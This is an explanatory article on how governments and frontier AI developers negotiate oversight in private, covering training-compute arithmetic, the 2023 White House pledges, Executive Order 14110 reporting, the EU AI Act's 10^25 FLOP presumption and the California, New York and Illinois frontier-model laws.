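# Closed-door negotiations between governments and AI developers over compute and training pace

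## Compute thresholds, training pace and closed-door arrangements

Governments and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, settle some oversight questions in private. They have discussed which models officials will test, which customers will get a model first and, recently, whether development should slow down. An understanding between a government and a developer is a closed-door arrangement if its existence, terms or proceedings are not public.

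Most of the arrangements that have come to light since 2023 concern testing, access and release. Nothing on the public record shows a government and a developer agreeing to cap the computation used to train a model, or to set how quickly the developer may move on to the next one. Both ideas are common in proposals, however, and a deal about release is easily mistaken for a deal about training.

### Counting a training run

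A language model consists mostly of parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random. In a training run, thousands of chips feed the model text in small pieces called tokens, compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides training into pre-training, the long main stage of next-token prediction, and post-training, in which the developer trains the model to follow instructions and improves skills such as coding.

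Training compute is the total number of operations that all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, take care to separate this total from a machine's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. For most language models a short formula gives the total closely enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

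The six is roughly two operations per parameter for each token's forward pass through the model, plus four for the backward pass that carries the correction back. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, treats the formula as the standard approximation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer it to companies that need to know whether the EU's rules for large models cover them.

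Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published the inputs, though it is now a historical one. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page, it ranked third of 67 models at its release in July 2024 and has since fallen to 162nd of 240. The model has 405 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta also reports.

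Dividing the total number of operations in a training run by the chips' combined speed gives the training time. Meta used up to about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each managing about 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) useful operations a second, so the run needs roughly 69 days. This estimate ignores interruptions, and Meta logged 466 of them in one 54-day stretch. The model card on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model, or about 80 days on 16,000 chips. The simple estimate is therefore around a seventh too low, which is close enough for most policy purposes.

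With half the chips the same run takes twice as long, about 137 days. (In practice slightly less, since Meta got 430 trillion operations a second out of each chip when it used 8,192 of them.) The same division works for any total:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16,000 chips | Time on 8,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 days | 4 days |
| 10^25 | 18 days | 36 days |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 69 days | 137 days |
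| 10^27 | 5 years | 10 years |

A limit on chips therefore also limits pace, but you can infer little about pace from a limit on total operations unless you know how many chips the developer has. A cluster of 16,000 chips would take five years to reach a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, while 320,000 of the same chips, running at the same speed, would reach it in three months.

Developers know at least roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Meta set its compute budget, then used small trial runs to work out how best to spend it. From these it estimated an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what it built. Heim and Koessler consider this predictability one of the main advantages of compute for regulators. The developer can report the figure before training, and a cloud provider can check it from chip use without seeing how the model works.

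The count leaves room for argument. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and *UberWeb* counts only that fraction. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time, so its 17 trillion tokens come to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25, more than Llama's. The Commission also counts the compute a developer spends on generating private training data, including discarded samples, but excludes testing and failed experiments. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and that developers repeat it for each new version. The Commission tolerates a 30% error in the estimate, which hardly matters when the limits under discussion are factors of ten apart, but the choice of which parameters to count does matter.

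### Thresholds and caps

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must do something, such as notify an authority or test the model, and may then continue. A compute cap is an amount the developer may not exceed. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which does not prohibit anyone from training a larger model.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an "initial filter". More compute tends to mean fewer prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but none of these relationships is exact. They would therefore use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, and base most safety measures on tests of what the model can do. A compute cap is hard to reconcile with that reasoning because it would use compute, the crudest measure, to trigger the most drastic restriction.

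*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes such a cap, concedes part of this. It says that limits based on the trained system's capabilities would be preferable, but that compute is the available proxy. The disagreement is partly about timing, because nobody can test a model's capabilities until much of the training is done, and someone who thinks the next model might be catastrophic will not want to wait for the results.

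The *International Agreement* text would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs from 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in about a week. It would also limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP, a rule aimed at the 50 to 100 models that already exceeded the main limit in mid-2025. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and require registration from 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was 38 times the 10^24 limit but less than 4% of the 10^27 cap, so under the second proposal the model would only need to be registered.

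*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, compares eight published proposals that bear directly on training compute. Only four give figures, and the amounts they prohibit range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. No public evidence shows a government proposing such a figure to a developer in private.

### What a limit on pace could limit

Training pace is how fast a developer moves from one frontier model to the next. A promise to slow down could apply to any of these:

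- the size of the next run, so that the developer trains on schedule but with fewer operations than it could afford;
- the interval between runs, whatever their size;
- the delay before internal deployment, the company's own use of the model, which matters because staff may use it to build the successor;
- the delay before release to customers.

A delay before release need not slow training. While a developer holds a model back from the public for a month, it can use the model to help develop its successor and start the next training run. For example, under the 2026 US review procedure in Executive Order 14409, as summarised in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, participating developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release to selected partners. The summary mentions no restrictions on training or on the developer's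 own use of the model.

The size of training runs and the interval between them are linked by the number of chips and by growth in compute. Heim and Koessler put the growth of pre-training compute at about fourfold a year as of 2024. At that rate, a developer that repeats last year's run uses a quarter of the compute the trend would predict, and one that delays a run by six months without enlarging it uses half. A fixed cap on run size has no effect until the trend reaches it, and then it stops further growth. A minimum interval between runs can constrain developers immediately, but each pause may end in a larger run.

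Neither kind of limit controls how much a developer gets out of each operation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many of a catalogued set of past improvements in AI methods researchers could still have developed under a cap on total operations or hardware. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow this sort of progress dramatically, even though one of its hardware caps would let each developer own only about five H100s. Future improvements may need larger experiments than past ones did, but the finding is still a reason to doubt that capability would stay constant under a fixed compute limit. The paper also mentions a cap that resets at regular intervals, which would itself limit pace.

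### Forms an arrangement can take

The least binding arrangement is a pledge, which a developer usually makes in public and which no statute compels it to keep. Several companies made such pledges to the White House in July 2023.

A testing agreement goes further, since the developer hands over a model. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in May 2026, according to Engadget's report *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, spoke about the collaborations on the record. According to press accounts of the deal, the companies would supply models with safeguards reduced or switched off. The agreements cover early access and testing, and the report mentions no limit on compute or training pace.

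Export licences are backed by law. A government can forbid companies to send chips abroad, or to give foreign users access to a model, without a licence, and it can attach conditions to that licence. Of the forms an arrangement can take, this one comes closest to controlling compute, because the number of chips determines how long training takes. But a chip licence governs what a buyer abroad can own and does not directly limit any particular training run.

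A public order can also rely on a classified procedure. Under Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The test is based on a model's cyber capabilities rather than a compute threshold, so a small model that is good at hacking could be covered. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to license models, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expects that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the process.

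Informal pressure leaves the least written record. In July 2026 The Insider's *Американские чиновники и разработчики ИИ установят стандарты для выпуска новых моделей*, a Russian-language report relaying the Financial Times, said that in the previous month OpenAI had put off the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and US authorities had demanded that Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two models. An unnamed White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve or reject releases and that all cooperation is voluntary, according to reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. Both accounts can be true, at least for OpenAI, because a company can be free to refuse a request and still judge that refusing would be unwise. The demand made of Anthropic is harder to reconcile with voluntary cooperation. Both cases concern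 access and release, with no sign of a limit on training.

### What stays secret

Sometimes even the existence of an arrangement is secret. The Insider's report also covers talks between US officials and AI companies on standards for releasing new models, including how long reviews should last and who should get access first. The public learned of the talks from unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times, about a week before the expected announcement.

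Other arrangements are publicly known, but few people know their terms. By August 2026 the US had a review process of this kind, and *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many of its details remained confidential. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American test with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems are public.

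The proceedings in a particular case, including what the testers found, what the officials asked for and what the company answered, often stay private even under a public law. The European Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" with developers while they are still training a model, and undertakes to protect trade secrets and security information that it obtains through supervision. An outsider can read the legal duty and work out whether it applies to a model, but may never learn what the two sides said to each other. The Commission's published text does cover the training period, but its stated purpose is to help companies comply and get their models to market on time, rather than to slow them down.

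When proceedings are secret, outsiders miss the details of one case. Secret terms are worse because outsiders can't tell whether either side is keeping them, and if the whole arrangement is secret, they have no reason to ask about it.

Both sides have reasons to want privacy. A developer that gives officials access to an unreleased model exposes designs, weaknesses and launch plans that would be useful to rivals, and Ropes & Gray advises companies to weigh the intellectual-property and competitive risks before they take part. Officials who published a test of hacking ability would show developers what to train for, and might also help attackers. Officials may also find it easier to ask for a delay, or to drop the request, in private. Compute totals are less sensitive than model tests because a third party can verify them without access to the model's architecture or training data.

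## Pledges and the first compute reports, 2023 to January 2025

In 2023 the US government tried to oversee frontier developers by first persuading them to make unenforceable public promises and then ordering them to file confidential reports. Britain and the US also obtained promises of early access to models.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, executives of seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) met President Biden privately at the White House. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (Yao 2023, *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices*). The executives pledged to follow a short list of commitments that the White House published that day.

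O'Brien and Miller (2023) wrote in an Associated Press report, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that the administration "brokered" the list. Several technology executives had met Biden and Vice President Harris at the White House in May. Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, defended the result in interviews. In September, he and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo convened eight more signatories, which the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024. The published text does not show what either side had asked for or given up.

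The companies made eight commitments. They would "red-team" their models, meaning attack them to find flaws, with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks and to a model's ability to copy itself. They would share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and with each other, guard their model weights (the trained parameters) against theft, and reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. The remaining four covered labels for AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

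None of these pledges limits training compute or pace. The July text applied only to models more powerful than the best then available in the industry, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it did not cover new models at GPT-4's level. The second group signed a version that covers any model more powerful than the company's own best, which makes more sense for a company behind the frontier.

Enforcement was the commitments' weak point. Zients told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2023), that the government would use "every lever" it had, but that it also needed legislation. O'Brien and Miller noted that the commitments named no one to audit the companies or hold them to account. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggested in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that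 broke a public pledge, for deceiving consumers. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### Early access in Britain and the United States

A month earlier, in June 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had told London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the British government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The evidence for this promise is his statement, which did not make clear whether access would come before release, since a company can give priority access to a model that is already on sale. In November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced a further understanding that governments and companies would work together on testing new models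 before release.

Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not given their latest models to what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. In June 2024, Anthropic said the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. Late that year, the British and American institutes published joint pre-release tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The companies therefore kept the promise in some cases, about a year late, though the delay is hard to judge without published terms.

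By then the American institute, which the government renamed CAISI in 2025, had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced them on 29 August 2024. Under these memoranda of understanding, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The announcement summarised the memoranda but did not include their text, and it did not specify how long before release testers would get a model or whether a company had to wait for the results. Like the British promise, the agreements concern access and testing, and the announcement mentioned no limit on compute or pace.

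### Scoring the pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the 16 signatories had kept their promises, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each with wording taken from the commitments. Two researchers independently scored the 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned a point only if its own public documents demonstrated the action, so leaks and press reports did not count.

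The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%.

Of the 16 companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, in both cases because of the August 2024 memoranda. The information had to be non-public, and testimony to Congress, sales of AI systems to agencies and membership of a government consortium did not count.

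Signatories scored lowest on the commitment to secure model weights. The paper's abstract gives the average score as 17%, but its results section gives 23%. The figures differ because Palantir receives zero in the paper's text and full marks in its tables. In either case, most signatories showed no evidence of meeting the commitment.

A zero is hard to interpret, though, because a company that guards its weights well may not disclose how. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, several of them because they make no models that generate either. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but presumably would have done so anyway to sell them.

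The study therefore measures disclosure, and without a before-and-after comparison it cannot show whether the pledges changed anyone's behaviour. Researchers who went through hundreds of documents could not establish whether the companies had kept some of their best-known promises, which arguably reflects worse on unchecked pledges than the 53% does. The threat of a deception case would also do little to enforce wording like "advancing privacy", because it is unclear what would break that promise. Wang and colleagues recommend precise promises fitted to each company's business, and suggest that signatories publish a report six months later on what they did.

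### The closed Senate forum

The commitments were meant as a stopgap until Congress acted. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, took up that work by holding nine "AI Insight Forums" with 165 guests between September and December 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The first, on 13 September, was the controversial one. Its guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and more than 60 senators attended, by Schumer's count in The Washington Times (2023). The organisers admitted neither press nor public and promised a summary afterwards, as VentureBeat reported in *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*.

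Schumer thought ordinary hearings, which revolve around senators' questions, were a poor way to learn about AI. He wanted the guests to argue with one another and look for consensus while senators "just listen" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings*).

Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected to the exclusion of the press and to the format, in which senators were "to sit there and ask no questions", as she said in an NPR report, Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023). She and the Republican Josh Hawley told reporters that it was wrong to let technology billionaires discuss regulation with senators behind closed doors, according to Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (2023). The same report quotes the complaint that Schumer had invited the "biggest monopolists in the world" to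 advise Congress. Maria Cantwell, another Democrat, did not understand why the meeting was closed but found it helpful.

Schumer also invited union leaders, civil rights groups and critics of the industry, which eased the worry that companies would hear only themselves. But their presence did not let people outside the room check what the companies had asked for.

The available details came from the participants. Cantwell said that everyone on the panel raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should regulate AI. That agreement meant very little, since the companies disagreed about how to regulate it. IBM gave reporters a preview of its chief executive's remarks, in which he opposed licensing AI because licences would "favor large, well-funded incumbents". O'Brien and Miller reported that Microsoft had endorsed a "licensing regime for highly capable models" in July. A licence requirement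 would matter a great deal to smaller developers, but the public could not see how the argument over it went. The press accounts describe advice to senators and mention no agreement on compute or pace.

### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

The forums were still running when Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

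According to the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), such a company had to report:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of its red-team tests, and what it had done to make the model safer.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they did not train models themselves.

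The definition of a dual-use model depends on capabilities, which are hard to establish in advance, so the order set numerical thresholds that would apply until Commerce wrote its own. The general threshold was training with more than 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with less than half that many. The order counted both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

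For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the reporting threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than for other models. This was presumably because biological models are smaller and more directly relevant to the weapons risk. Sixteen H100 chips running at the speed Meta got from its own would reach 10^23 operations in about six months.

A cluster became reportable at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, if its machines were in a single data centre and had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. Nvidia rates an H100 at roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The 16,000 chips that Meta used for Llama would have been far below it. They could still have completed a 10^26 training run in about six months, which would have been reportable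 under the rule for models even though the cluster itself was not.

Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious hacking. The triggers in section 4.2 create reporting duties but do not limit how much compute a developer can use.

The main reports were legally based on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to keep American industry able to supply the military. It lets the president demand information, by subpoena if necessary, to study the defence industry. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticised the order's reliance on this law. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce later argued that weapons makers and cybersecurity firms would need these models to stay competitive, so the government had to know who was building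 them and whether they were reliable. This argument fits questions about supply better than questions about whether a model can replicate itself, although Commerce also cited the need to prepare for adversaries' use of such models.

Under this law, companies reported to the Commerce Department, which had to keep their answers confidential. The Act forbids publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

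On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified. Eight months later it estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds, a range too wide to reveal anything about the replies.

### The quarterly rule and the revocation

On 11 September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to replace the one-off survey with regular reports. It kept the two main compute figures and changed the conditions around them:

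| Trigger | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General model | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | more than 10^23 operations | more than 10^23, in a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical speed | 10^20 operations per second | more than 10^20, not counting sparsity |
| Cluster's network | over 100 gigabits a second | over 300 gigabits a second |
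| Cluster's location | one data centre | no such condition |

Sparsity lets chips skip some calculations that involve zeros. Chipmakers sometimes include it in their advertised speeds, so without the exclusion of sparsity, a cluster could have looked twice as fast as it usually was. Dropping the single-site condition would have added clusters spread over several buildings, if the links between them were fast enough.

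Each quarter, a company would email the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send detailed questions on training, weight security and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The bureau expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

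Of the American measures in this period, the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule came closest to addressing training pace. Officials would have known months ahead when a developer planned its next large training run, and could have tracked each quarter whether runs were getting bigger or closer together, but the rule gave them no power to delay one. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, opposed using compute thresholds in the rule at all. The bureau acknowledged that its threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so at first the rule would have applied mostly to future models.

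The proposed reporting rule never took effect. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed it as still a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had finalised the rule. Wang and colleagues point out that the voluntary commitments stayed in place.

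The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. Commerce's power to collect information under the Act came from an older order, Executive Order 13603, so a later president could ask for the same reports again while the Act remains in force. State laws later used the same figure of 10^26 operations.

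## Compute thresholds in public law, 2024 to 2026

Public rules are the main alternative to private bargaining. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois impose duties on developers that train a model using more than a fixed amount of compute. The thresholds and most of the duties are public. The thresholds do not cap training, and none of the four laws sets a training pace.

### The EU presumption

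The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

A model can enter this category in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as it stood in July 2026. It can have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Or the Commission can designate it as having equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria for designation in *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and compute. An unusually capable small model could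 therefore still come under the strict rules.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the initial threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies then developed. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of compute. The Commission can amend the threshold through secondary legislation as algorithms and hardware improve, but it was still 10^25 floating-point operations in July 2026.

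According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Developers usually set a compute budget before training, so the two weeks can begin before training does. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model qualifies, which makes it a form of compute reporting, though only to officials.

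The developer can contest the presumption in the same notification, but it has to show that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. DLA Piper's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says that the argument must rest on what the model can do. A developer that notifies early has no finished model to test, so it would have to argue from forecasts or smaller trial models. If the argument fails, the model stays in the category. If the Commission itself designated the model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

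The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The Act does not require the list to include any developer's compute total.

### Investigations by the AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

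*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets European Commission officials ask for source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a prima facie infringement and a risk of serious damage. No published American testing agreement gives officials that much power over release. The regulation does not address stopping a training run.

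Most of an investigation would still happen in private. The company can see the file only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. It then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read unredacted documents, but cannot show them to their client. The right of access does not cover the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities.

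Outsiders see less than that, because the Commission generally may not disclose business secrets it obtains in these proceedings. But it can make companies justify each confidentiality claim, document by document, and supply a version for disclosure. It can also overrule an objection where there is an overriding interest in disclosure.

The regulation also leaves room to negotiate. It refers to a "structured dialogue" with a developer and to commitments that the Commission can make binding. Under Article 93 of the Act, a developer can offer measures to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can accept them and take no further action. The talks would look much like a closed-door arrangement, but they would end in a formal decision with legal force, under a procedure published in advance.

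### Who helped to write the EU Code

The Act states its duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet them. Independent experts chaired the drafting, which involved around 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that participants had not been on equal terms. Model developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants could only submit written comments and join large online meetings. The groups said this access had helped the industry weaken the text.

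The Commission replied that everyone who had answered its open call had the same chance to take part. It had also announced the workshops in advance, saying that model developers were the code's potential signatories, and had promised the other participants minutes.

The Commission's defence is stronger against the charge of secrecy than against the charge of privilege. Participants knew that the workshops existed and could see successive drafts, which is far more than the public knew about the American talks on release standards in 2026. But those who could only read a workshop's minutes had no chance to argue in it. It is harder to establish whether the workshops changed the code, since a company could have won the same concession with a good written comment. In any case, the dispute was about how developers should manage risk once their models are in the strict category. The 10^25 threshold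 was already in the Act, and the code could not have turned it into a cap.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) was the first of the three state laws, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share most of its wording. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold.

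| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need annual revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Dates | Signed September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Company filing from 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
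| Developer publishes | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report and a summary |
| Goes only to officials | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal deployment, normally every three months | Same | Same, plus any unredacted audit report that officials hold |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
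| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats; $1,000 a day for failing to file | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

Each law centres on a safety framework, in which a large developer describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, secures its weights and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Catastrophic risk means a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer writes its own framework and must follow it. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

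This is stricter than the White House commitments of 2023, because breaking a published promise can now lead to a penalty. But developers still choose most of the promises. A cautious framework also gives a developer more ways to violate it than a vague one does, which is a reason to expect some vagueness.

The penalties are small relative to revenue. The full duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so a first fine of $1 million would be less than 0.2% of a company's revenue. Only state attorneys general can seek these penalties, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, as Wilson Sonsini notes in a comparison of the three laws. In California, employees who report risks can sue if their employer retaliates.

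New York and Illinois come closer to licensing than California does. In both states, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid towards the cost of supervision. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. New York will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Neither law makes the filing conditional on the size of the next training run, so it serves as a register and gives officials no way to influence the pace of training.

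### What the public learns from the state laws

The three state laws use training compute to determine which developers must comply, but none requires them to publish how much compute they used in training, the size of the cluster or the date of the next run. Executive Order 14110 had at least required developers to report that information to officials. Under the state laws, the report that accompanies a new model must cover matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. An outsider can infer that a company on New York's list has passed, or plans to pass, 10^26 operations, but not by how much.

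Information about internal deployment, which bears on training pace, is confidential too. The states ask for regular summaries of its risks, but each law exempts those summaries from public records requests. Developers can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

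California will publish anonymised totals of serious incidents from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Because few companies are above the threshold, officials may struggle to give much detail without revealing which company they mean. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury or meets one of the other tests.

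Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies claim. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's audit requirement as the first in American law for large AI developers. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company and must see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company then publishes a redacted report within 30 days. The state's right of access also covers only a redacted copy, so a private auditor may see more than the officials who enforce the law.

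All three laws let developers meet some state duties by complying with federal standards. In California and New York, this applies to incident reporting. Illinois would treat compliance with a suitable federal law, regulation or guidance document as compliance with its whole Act, but only if the federal standard requires equivalent independent audits. A confidential federal review without such audits would not qualify.

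These laws were also negotiated partly in private. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after negotiating amendments with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Those talks were private, but the legislature then had to pass the amendments as a public bill, so a reader can compare the two versions and see what changed, even without knowing who asked for the changes.

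### How a fixed threshold ages

A threshold that stands still becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Suppose that a dangerous capability needs *k* times the threshold today, and that better methods divide the compute needed for it by *g* every year. The capability slips under the threshold after

years = log *k* / log *g*

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that now needs ten times the threshold compute could be trained below the threshold in about 2.1 years. With sixfold yearly improvement, it would take about 1.3 years. A model equivalent to Llama 3.1 405B could be trained below the EU threshold in about 15 months at the slower rate and nine months at the faster one.

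*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold yearly improvement. Its range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly improvements of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so sixfold is somewhat faster than the data supported. A sixfold rate is still worth considering because the data came from before developers began to rely heavily on reasoning models.

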